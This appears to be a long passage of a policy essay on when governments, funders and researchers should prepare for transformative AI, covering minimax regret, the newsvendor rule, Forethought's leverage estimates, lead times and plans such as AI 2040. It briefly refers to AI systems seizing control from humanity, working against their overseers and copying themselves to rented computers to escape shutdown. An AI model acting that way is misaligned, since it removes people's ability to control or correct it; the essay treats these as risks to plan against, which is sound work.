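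However, the minimax regret answer depends heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that two extreme scenarios determine the result for a wide class of cost functions. If the agency can choose any date, its largest regret comes from either the earliest arrival or the latest one. These two regrets are equal when the ready date lies a fraction c_early / (c_early + c_late) of the way from the earliest arrival to the latest. With arrivals between 2028 and 2036 and c_late four times c_early, that is a fifth of the way, or the middle of 2029, and the 2031 scenario has no effect on it.

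This is the same fraction as in the newsvendor rule. Minimax regret therefore gives the date that the newsvendor rule would give if the probability were spread evenly between the two extremes. The planner doesn't have to choose a distribution, but in this example the result is the same as choosing a rather strange one.

The late extreme can distort the answer as badly as the early one. Suppose the agency uses the ends of Ord's 80% interval, three years and a hundred years after 2026, as its extremes. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, minimax regret, which people adopt out of caution, puts the ready date a tenth of the way from 2029 to 2126, which is late in 2038. With the same forecast and ratio, the newsvendor rule gives 2029, nearly ten years earlier.

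An earlier scenario can also change the decision. With the three dates in the table, if each year of lateness adds 2.5 to the regret, the largest regret is 8 for being ready in 2028 and 7.5 for 2031, so the agency chooses 2031. If we add a scenario in which the AI arrives in 2027, and a crash programme that would have the team ready that year, the largest regret for 2031 rises to 10, because the team could be four years late. The largest regret is still 8 for 2028 and is 9 for the crash programme, so the agency switches to 2028.

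The crash programme changed the agency's choice of date even though the agency rejected it. If the new scenario is added without any option for being ready in 2027, the team will be late in that scenario whatever the agency does, and 2031 remains the best date. Anderson and Zachary show that rejected options often affect minimax regret decisions in this way. They warn that people can manipulate a decision by proposing options that they do not expect anyone to choose.

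Anderson and Zachary also give a real example. In 2015 National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It used five main scenarios and 14 variations, and priced unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme variations gave the same answer on their own, so the five main scenarios had made no difference. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still worried about how extreme those two variations were.

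An agency that uses this rule therefore needs a plausibility floor, a minimum probability that a scenario must have before it can affect the plan. Otherwise anyone who wants an earlier date could get one by writing a scenario with an earlier arrival. Setting a floor means the agency has to judge probability, but only roughly, which is easier than estimating a full distribution. The agency should apply the same floor to scenarios with very late arrivals.

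Anderson and Zachary suggest a related remedy: divide the scenarios into core and extreme ones, and require that no extreme scenario be more likely than its core scenario. Suppose that AI could arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2036, that each year of being late adds 3 to the regret and each year of being early adds 1, and that the agency treats 2031 as its core scenario. Under ordinary minimax regret, the agency would choose to be ready in 2028, because the largest regret is 8, against 9 for 2031. Under the new requirement, the worst case for a ready date of 2028 is an even chance of arrival in 2031 or 2036, with an average regret of 5.5. The worst case for 2031 is an equal chance of arrival in each of the three years, with an average of about 4.7. The agency therefore chooses 2031, having judged only that arrival in 2031 is at least as likely as in either of the other years.

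### RAND on the asymmetry of costs

Most people who favour an early date argue for it without calculating it, on the grounds that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives both sides of this argument under the heading "The Asymmetry of Costs".

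If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, before governments were prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators might respond chaotically. If it did not arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring, all of which it could use anyway.

Money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for present problems. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and prevent useful research whose loss nobody can measure. Sarma and colleagues note that these harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people easily give them less weight than a vivid disaster. They also warn that the argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending" if taken to extremes.

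Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should favour actions that are useful in many different futures. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* similarly proposes a US government response that would work across a range of timelines. For security policies, however, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building evaluation infrastructure too early. They would have governments adjust policies on jobs and retraining in response to observable effects, although the programmes would need years of preparation.

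The recommendation on security is reasonable, but it doesn't give a date. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the newsvendor rule sets the date at the 25th percentile, which is about 2032 on Ord's distribution. If being late is thirty times as bad, the rule sets it at roughly the 3rd percentile, which falls before 2029. Both ratios fit the claim that being late is much worse than being early. That claim supports planning for a date earlier than the median, but justifying 2027 in particular requires an estimate of the ratio.

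The ratio also varies between measures. Most of the harms that RAND lists against early action come from regulation, and a response team causes few of them. A licensing system for AI models might cost developers £200m for each year it came too early and the public £400m for each year it came too late. The ratio is then 2, so the government should introduce the system when the probability of arrival reaches a third. The response team, with a ratio of 9, should be ready when the probability reaches a tenth. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the government would have the team ready in 2027 and the licences in place in 2028 or 2029. The government can set a different date for each measure, and a single date, though convenient, would probably be wrong for some of them.

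Sarma and colleagues would probably object to this much calculation. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around point estimates. Their caution is reasonable, because nobody has a track record of predicting a one-time event like this. Their objection applies less to inverting the rule than to using it to choose a date. If a 2027 plan is justified only when being late is at least three times as bad as being early, an agency can often tell whether that condition holds without knowing the exact ratio.

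### Whether early preparation is cheap

The asymmetry argument assumes that being early does little harm. But an agency that set up a response team too early would have to do more than pay salaries. It would have to retrain its staff as AI changed, and some of them would leave if they had nothing to do. The money would also be unavailable for other uses. Professional Security reports that the Budget that funded Britain's agentic security unit provided another £120m for the AI Security Institute. Each £10m spent on an idle team would pay for a twelfth of that.

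If £10m spent elsewhere would prevent £30m of harm, an idle year costs £30m rather than £10m. The ratio then falls from 9 to 3, and the right date moves from the 10th percentile to the 25th. That is a move from 2027 to about 2028 on Kokotajlo's distribution, and from 2029 to about 2032 on Ord's.

The correction can instead favour an earlier date if the team can deal with today's incidents while it waits. If that work is worth £7m a year, each year of being early costs only £3m, the ratio rises to 30, and the agency should be ready at about the 3rd percentile. If the work is worth £10m or more a year, being early has no net cost, and the team is a no-regret measure that the agency should set up as soon as it can, whatever the forecast.

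The newsvendor rule leaves out the cost of hurrying. An agency that wants a team within a year may have to pay consultants or outbid the AI companies for staff. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance of arrival rises from 10% to 27% between the ready dates of 2027 and 2028, averaging about 18.5%. Waiting until 2028 would save about £8m in idle costs but add almost £17m in expected damage. The agency should therefore accept up to about £8.5m in additional costs to be ready in 2027. Above that, 2028 is the better date, even though being late costs nine times as much as being early.

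### Whether large stakes justify any date

The warning about unlimited spending is harder to answer, because the newsvendor rule gives an earlier percentile as c_late grows, and for an infinite loss it gives the first moment at which arrival is possible. Suppose the government values avoiding a global catastrophe at £10 trillion, and having the team ready at arrival would reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000. L is then £1bn, and under the yearly rule a £10m team is worth paying for whenever the chance of arrival is above 1% a year. Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts are both well above that. A government that placed a large enough value on avoiding the catastrophe could justify the team at almost any probability of arrival.

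Higher stakes can move the date only so far, because nobody can be ready earlier than the work allows. Once the date has moved from "by 2027" to "as soon as possible", raising the stakes further doesn't change it. But higher stakes could still justify making the team larger and larger, so the limit on the date does not remove the problem.

A better answer is that the same stakes apply to everything else the government could do about the catastrophe. Suppose that another £10m of safety research would reduce its probability by one in 50,000, whenever the AI arrived. If the catastrophe is valued at £10 trillion, the research is worth £200m. The real cost of a year of readiness is therefore £200m, and the team is the better use of the money only if the chance of arrival that year is above 20%. That threshold depends only on how effective the team and the research are, because doubling the value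 placed on the catastrophe would double the value of both.

On these invented numbers, the research would be the better choice at the 11% a year from Kokotajlo's March distribution, and the team would be better at a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The size of the catastrophe still matters when the government decides how much to spend on AI risks in total, but it does not justify giving any particular share to measures for 2027. To claim that share, the agency would need evidence that its team could stop an incident.

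## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

An organisation with a limited budget has to divide it between measures that would help if advanced AI arrived soon and measures that take longer to work. Many people who work on AI risk think early arrival should get more than its probability alone would justify, so a 25% chance of it would warrant more than a quarter of the budget. Fewer people will be ready if AI arrives early, and AI that arrives suddenly may be more dangerous, so the same effort might do more good. This leverage argument is about dividing a budget among many measures, whereas the newsvendor rule sets the date by which a single measure should be ready.

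### Origins of the leverage argument

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered when to work on existential risks. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought recruiting and training people and working out which problems matter could be worth ten times as much if done early. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he advised the field to spend the next decade mostly on growth and direction.

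Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, examined how uncertainty about when AI will arrive affects the allocation of safety work. If AI comes early, only the people already working on safety can do anything about it. If it comes late, many others will have joined them and would have done most of the easy work anyway.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work, so that each doubling adds the same amount. One additional unit of work then matters in inverse proportion to the total. The value of additional work on early arrival, relative to late arrival, is

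(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well people can target the problem today, and r is all the work it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

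His second model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. On the logarithmic assumption, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the larger number of future researchers no longer reduces the value of working on late arrival. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, 0.22, and the ratio of the work already done on each problem, 3. Their product is 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

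Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models. Individual estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and he noted that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the result. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that people might be investing too little in preparing for early arrival.

"Early" in his paper meant before about 2035, but people now apply the same argument to the next two or three years. Multiplier's newsletter article *Timelines to what?* condenses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's case into two points. The first is neglect, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. The second is that research aimed at the near future is more tractable because it can study the companies and models that exist now, while research aimed at a distant arrival has to speculate about how people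 will be building AI by then.

### Forethought's three scenarios

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill questioned the argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which they call a rough research note. They compare scenarios in which fully automated AI research, meaning that AI can do all the work of improving AI, arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

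In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI, and progress after automation is very fast because it comes mainly from better software. Governments have invested little in safety and have signed no binding agreements. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but has no time to spend most of the money.

By 2035, AI at today's level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, although China may have overtaken it, especially if China can make its own advanced chips. AI investment may have slumped, and other companies or a government project may have replaced the current leaders. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be ahead. Progress after automation is slower in each later scenario, which gives institutions more warning and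 more time to use AI labour that people can still control.

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of affecting the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to improve what happens if they do not, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI.

Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

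Trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of no takeover

The usual leverage argument covers only the first term of takeover impact. Preventing a takeover achieves much less if a dictator then gains permanent control of the world than if a free society follows. So it matters whether avoiding takeover in 2027 is likely to lead to as good a future as avoiding it in 2035.

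### How they valued the future

To estimate this, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that humanity must pass four tests to reach such a future. They each estimated the probability of passing each test, assuming that there is no takeover and that humanity has passed the earlier tests. "Good enough values" means that enough people with influence start from values that careful reflection would turn into the right ones. The last test is whether those people then reflect well and can trade fairly with people who want other things.

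| Test | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

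Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows how a later date lowers the risk from the United States but raises the risk from China. For 2027, she gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else and, if it did, a 22% risk that fewer than 20 people would seize power there, for a combined risk of about 19%. She gave China a 10% chance of the same advantage and a 50% risk of such a seizure, which adds 5%. The total is about 24%, leaving the 76% in the table. For 2035, the American part falls to 5.5% but the Chinese part rises to 15%, so the total risk hardly changes.

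Dividing 0.27 by 0.21 gives about 1.3, and dividing 0.068 by 0.044 gives about 1.5. The Forethought note therefore claims that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. If the two scenarios were equally likely, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

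The 2035 future also came out 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would bring the upper end of that range down to about 75%.)

Most of the 2035 scenario's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two tests, which are the hardest to judge. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses". If both authors gave the final test the same probability for 2027 and 2035, the advantage would be about 20–30%. A government that only wanted to avoid dictatorship and catastrophe could drop the last two tests, which would shrink the advantage to about 5%. The value of the future is therefore a strong reason to favour 2035 only for those who share the assumption about near-best futures.

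Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the 2027 future as the most valuable. They see their main contribution as the conceptual point that leverage depends on both how much risk people can remove and what follows a success.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

The note gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who work on takeover, know the field well and can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and these researchers and policymakers may be able to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in that scenario.

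Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. People working on trajectory impact should tentatively focus on even later dates, such as 2045. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely if it has longer to prepare.

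The greater danger of early arrival therefore strengthens the case for working on takeover, because there is more risk to remove, but it also lowers the chance that improvements to the rest of the future will ever matter. Taylor and MacAskill mention one reason early arrival may not be more dangerous. Today's models gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and whatever replaces them might not.

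The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note appeared, and is now about one year away. The estimates of what each future is worth don't depend on the date, but people can now remove less risk before 2028. Taylor and MacAskill placed the highest leverage for takeover work on timelines of 2 to 10 years, a range that only just included their early scenario. Counted from now, that range begins around the end of 2028. Someone already doing safety research at an AI company can still use the next twelve months, but someone who must first change careers probably can't. For funders, the case against concentrating on 2027 has become stronger.

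The note doesn't consider how likely early arrival is, but the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts much earlier since January. A planner who adopts the new probabilities also has to lower the estimate of what can still be done before an early arrival. Otherwise, work aimed at early arrival will look better than it is.

### A break-even calculation

A funder can combine all of this by multiplying three numbers for each scenario: its probability, how much the money would reduce takeover risk, and the value of the future that follows.

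Suppose that the early scenario has a probability of 15% and the medium scenario 45%, and that the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the medium one. These are invented numbers, though 1.4 is the middle of the range in the Forethought note. If R is the reduction in risk, the two kinds of work are equally good when

0.15 × R_early × 1 = 0.45 × R_medium × 1.4

Early work therefore has to reduce risk 4.2 times as much as work on the medium scenario (0.63 / 0.15). If £10m spent on the medium scenario would cut the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, £10m spent on the early one would have to cut it by 0.42 percentage points.

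The threshold depends much more on the probabilities than on the value of the future. Lowering the value ratio from 1.4 to 1.05, the ratio for the government above, would reduce the threshold from 4.2 to 3.15. The table keeps the ratio at 1.4 and varies the probabilities.

| Probability of early arrival | Probability of medium arrival | How many times as much risk early work must remove |
|---:|---:|---:|
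| 10% | 45% | 6.3 |
| 15% | 45% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.8 |

Neglect alone can give a rough idea of whether early work clears these thresholds. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community, which includes many people working on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. If total AI safety work grows at those rates, it will be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Cotton-Barratt assumes that returns to work are logarithmic, in which case additional work would be 2.1 to 6 times as effective in the early scenario.

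The threshold of 4.2 corresponds to growth of about 20% a year, which is towards the top of the range. With a 25% chance of early arrival, growth of 11% would be enough. With a 10% chance, even 25% growth would not quite be enough.

This estimate probably overstates the value of work aimed at early arrival, because it assumes that a project begun now can finish in time and won't make the field grow. As in Cotton-Barratt's second model, a project that draws in new people loses much of the advantage it gets from the early scenario being neglected. But governments could start spending heavily on safety before 2035, which would make the early scenario even more neglected by comparison. Leverage can therefore justify giving early arrival several times the effort that its probability alone would, but only if there is a project that would work within a year.

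### Ord's case for a broad portfolio

Ord accepts part of the leverage argument. In his March 2026 Forethought article, he strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks that specialists in AI risk already hedge heavily and may even be betting on early arrival, although he admits that it is hard to see everything they are working on. He made the same distinction in January in a forum discussion, *Propose a debate topic*, where he said that most citizens and politicians do not neglect long timelines.

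The two groups therefore need opposite corrections. Ord's median of 2038 does not justify a ministry having no plan for AI arriving before 2030. A safety organisation that has already cancelled every project longer than two years should not cancel more because of the leverage argument.

Ord begins his case for the longer projects by arguing that the world may change a lot. Today's language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and within another nine the leading companies may have failed, China may lead in chips, and high unemployment may have made strict AI laws popular. Plans that depend on the people now in charge would then be less useful, while some policies that look hopeless today might be possible.

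Some of the most valuable work also takes years. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also lists starting new research fields, earning doctorates and building senior careers in government. In all of these examples, most of the benefit comes long after the work begins.

His main example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to any real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later. To be equally worthwhile, the book therefore has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that has an immediate effect.

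Early leverage raises the value the book needs to have. Suppose the alternative is a short policy report worth 1 if AI arrives late and 4 if it arrives early. The report's expected value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6, so to match it the book has to be worth 2 if AI arrives late. That is well above 1.25, but still modest for a project that might found a field. With Kokotajlo's March median of 2030, a five-year book would keep less than half its value. Ord allows for this kind of early leverage, and guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

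Unfinished work may also keep some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could direct the first AIs capable of research towards a neglected problem. A commenter replied that short timelines must devalue such research at least a little, which seems right. Nesov's point applies better to a research agenda, which an AI could take over, than to a half-built organisation.

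Ord returned to the subject in an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). His median had not changed, but he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. He thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Feeling foolish later doesn't show that the decision was wrong when they made it.

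### Why a community can split its effort and one person often cannot

In the same interview, Ord recommends that people specialise, so that somebody is working on each plausible period without anyone having to cover them all. This works because of diminishing returns.

Suppose that a community has 100 researchers, and that the chance of success in each scenario rises with the logarithm of the number working on it. With the probabilities of 15% and 45% and the value ratio of 1.4, the community should choose x, the number working on early arrival, to maximise

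0.15 × ln(x) + 0.63 × ln(100 − x)

The best number of researchers to assign to early arrival is 19. Suppose that 200 more people will join later, in time to help with medium arrival but not with early arrival. The second term becomes 0.63 × ln(300 − x), and the best number rises to 58. The early group triples because early arrival is now more neglected relative to medium arrival, even though the forecast hasn't changed. If more than about 420 people would join later, all of the present researchers should work on early arrival and leave the rest to the newcomers.

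If the hundred researchers are already divided close to the best split, one more person would add about as much to either group, so an individual researcher can choose the group that suits their skills. Dividing their own time between the two would often be worse, because half a doctorate is worth little and a person who spends half of each week on an urgent one-year project may finish it too late. A large funder's position is closer to that of the whole community, because its grants can noticeably change how crowded an area is.

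*Timelines to what?* describes someone choosing between working through 2027 and 2028 and taking a master's degree. Greenblatt places about 15% of what the article calls "decision importance" before 2029 and 85% later, with 40% after 2036. If we treat these as shares of a person's potential impact, taking the degree gives up 15%, so it has to make the remaining 85% at least 18% more valuable to compensate. If work before 2029 counted three times as much because it is neglected, the improvement would have to be 53%. A student with no contacts in the field might expect that much improvement from a degree, but an experienced researcher probably wouldn't.

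### What advisers and developers plan on

The career adviser 80,000 Hours has shifted its effort towards early arrival. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it narrowed its work to helping people make the development of AGI go well, while keeping its older material available. One version of the statement calls AGI plausible "within the next decade" and another "by 2030". A reader deciding whether to begin a five-year doctorate in 2025 could reach opposite conclusions from the two versions. The strategy 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 keeps the focus on advanced AI and includes helping people adjust their plans as the world changes.

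*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that timelines are uncertain and that very capable AI before 2030 is plausible. It recommends that AI developers take an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place at short notice if such AI came early. Research that takes longer to become useful can continue alongside it.

Sarma and colleagues advise funders to pay for research to reduce the uncertainties that decisions depend on. They also warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies forecast. A funder that gives early arrival a larger share of its budget therefore has to find measures that can work that quickly.

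## Choosing measures that suit an early date

An organisation can find measures that would work in time by comparing each one's lead time with the time that is left.

### Lead time and the latest start

The latest an organisation can start a measure is the date it wants to be ready minus the lead time. If a government wants AI inspectors at work by the end of 2029 and needs three years to recruit and train them, it has to begin by the end of 2026.

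Suppose the government is making its plan at the end of 2026, will review it a year later, and is considering three measures. A small response team, with staff borrowed from other departments, would take one year to set up. The inspectors would take three years. A programme to train new specialists, from the start of a doctorate to a first senior post, would take six. The table gives the latest start for each measure under three planning baselines.

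| Measure | Ready by end of 2027 | Ready by end of 2029 | Ready by end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response team (one year) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
| Inspectors (three years) | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2029 |
| Training programme (six years) | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |

The government only has to decide now on measures that must start before the next review. Under the 2032 baseline, the training programme is the only such measure. Moving the baseline to 2029 adds the inspectors, but the response team can still wait for another review and better evidence. The response team becomes urgent only under the 2027 baseline.

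Under a 2032 baseline, the government would have to start the training programme today, but under the two earlier baselines it is already too late to start. A planner who adopts 2027 and cancels every measure that cannot be ready by then would therefore cancel the one that most needs to start now if AI arrives in the 2030s.

Missing a measure's latest start date is not enough reason to cancel it, because the baseline is not a prediction. If the government started recruiting inspectors today, they would be ready at the end of 2029. Ord's distribution gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then, and Kokotajlo's distribution from March gives roughly a 40% chance for expert-level AI. On either forecast, the inspectors would probably be ready in time, and they might still be useful if they were a year late.

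Lead times are uncertain too, and public projects often overrun. If the inspectors are equally likely to be ready in three years or four, a government that starts three years before its ready date has only an even chance of meeting it. To be confident of being ready by the end of 2029, it should have started at the end of 2025.

Some measures have a cheap first stage that the government can complete before it commits to the rest. Suppose the inspectors would cost £30m, including £2m for a first year of drafting the law and designing the training. If the government spends the £2m now, it can wait for next year's review and still have inspectors by the end of 2029. If it does nothing until the review, the earliest possible date is the end of 2030. If there is a 20% chance that the review will call for inspectors as soon as possible, and having them a year sooner is worth £20m, the first stage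 has an expected benefit of £4m, twice its cost.

### No-regret measures, hedges and bets

A measure's lead time determines when the government must decide on it. The measure's merit also depends on what happens if the government takes it and AI arrives late.

Let G be the gain from a measure if arrival is early, D the damage it does if arrival is late, and p the probability of early arrival. The measure is worth taking when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means that

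p > D / (G + D)

A no-regret measure has a D of zero or less, so it passes at any probability. D is small compared with G for a hedge and large for a bet. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Type | Gain if early | Net result if late | Required probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis | No-regret | £20m | £1m gain | None |
| Drafting powers to shut down a model that has copied itself to rented computers | Hedge | £50m | £2m loss | 4% |
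| Merging the leading AI companies into one government project | Bet | £900m | £300m loss | 25% |

The hedge is worth taking at the earlier estimate of a 25% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027, and anywhere in that estimate's range of 10% to 50%. On average, the bet loses £180m if the chance is 10%, breaks even at 25% and gains £300m at 50%. A government that avoids bets can therefore act without deciding which forecaster to believe.

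*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends a measure close to the first one in the table. Governments would choose a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance, and check which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would help in a response. Both steps cost little. The paper cites research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments had built such networks of contacts during past crises rather than before them.

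The design of a measure can change its type. Suppose that a licensing law for AI models would be worth £1bn if expert-level AI arrived by the end of 2027, and would cost developers £200m for each year that it came too early. If arrival were ten years away, the law would cost £2bn, so the government would need a 67% chance of early arrival to justify it. If the law expired after two years unless parliament renewed it, the most it could cost for nothing would be £400m, and the required probability would fall to 29%. With a one-year limit it would be 17%, which is below the 25% estimate. (This assumes that parliament really would let an unnecessary law expire.)

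In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues instead sort policies by how sensitive they are to timelines, so for security they would plan for early arrival, but for jobs they would wait for visible effects. Waiting works only if the response is quick. If job losses took a year to appear in official statistics and a retraining programme took three more to build, the first workers to lose their jobs would wait four years for help. A government could shorten the wait by designing the courses and passing the necessary law now, so that only the number of places depends on what happens.

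### A company plan for 2027

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a rough plan for how to prepare in case AI can replace the top researchers at an AI company by 2027. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans that outsiders could criticise, and he hoped others would write better plans than his. He thought people who expected such AI later also needed a plan for the early date, as long as they considered it plausible.

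The plan has two layers. The first is what he saw as the minimum, including ways for people to follow what an AI is doing, limit the harm it could do if it worked against them, and protect it from theft. The second is work that would also reduce the risk but matters less if time is short. He assumed that researchers would make no major breakthrough in alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, and would have to rely on roughly the methods they already had. That assumption is sensible for any early baseline, because nobody can estimate the lead time of a method that doesn't exist yet.

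One reader replied that the plan assumed governments would not act in time and left almost everything to the companies. A plan for the same date could instead focus on getting the US government to oversee AI development well. Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable for a company, which cannot count on a government to help, but it would make no sense for a government, which is planning its own actions.

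Governments have since acted, but mainly by asking companies for information. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that mandatory incident reporting relies on someone in government being able to verify the report, contain the problem and repair the damage, and the laws do not specify who will do this. Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy so that any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. A plan that relies on one company pausing for safety is therefore harder to defend now than in January 2025.

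The date has held up better. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast AI of about this level for 2027, the same year that Hobbhahn had used almost two years earlier. Preparations have not kept up. Zvi wrote that month that he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. Measures that have a lead time of more than a year will not be ready by that date if they are started now.

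### The dates in AI 2040

*AI 2040* is a plan for governments that assumes more time. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, a deal that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for company executives, explains why the team chose 2030. When work on Plan A started, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, thought there was a roughly even chance that AI research would be fully automated by 2030. Kokotajlo had given similar odds for 2027 when the team began its first scenario. By basing each scenario on a different person's median, the team spreads its scenarios across the dates it considers possible.

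Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts in August. At that point, the story's date was close to Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher and more than a year later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said he expected things to go somewhat faster than in the story. If the authors' November forecast of 2027 is right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years after the AI it is meant to restrain.

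A planner who accepts the November forecast cannot simply bring the story forward by two years, because the deal takes time to reach and carry out. In Hamamoto's summary, Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027, AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and the president proposes a deal only after that. Both countries spend the rest of 2029 declaring their large chip purchases, inspecting each other's data centres and installing devices there that detect the training of new models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

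Verification therefore takes most of a year, even in a story where both governments want it to succeed. To finish by the end of 2027, they would have to agree almost immediately, without the two years of political change that make the deal possible in the story.

Some parts of Plan A would still suit an earlier date. Its first declarations cover companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $100m. A government could require these declarations from its own companies next year without waiting for China. This would be a hedge, since filling in forms does little harm if AI arrives late. The plan also has both countries pause all new training in 2029, which would be a bet, because the pause would delay useful products and research for little benefit if dangerous AI were twenty years away.

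The team does not expect governments to follow the plan. Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a near-unrestrained race at 25% to 50%. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals under Plan A, and a 25% chance in the race. On these numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by almost half a point, so it could be worth promoting a plan that governments probably won't adopt. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, though, and they apply only if each plan begins in early 2029.

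### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story to apply scenario scrutiny, its test of whether a policy can succeed in a detailed and plausible story. The team thinks most AI policies fail this test because they turn out less likely to work than they seemed, or have side effects their supporters had not admitted. People rarely apply the test because they have little to gain from finding problems in their own proposals, and examining a rival's proposal this closely is a lot of work.

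The team recommends the deal and predicts its later effects. A critic can therefore accept that the two countries might sign it and still argue that the effects would be different.

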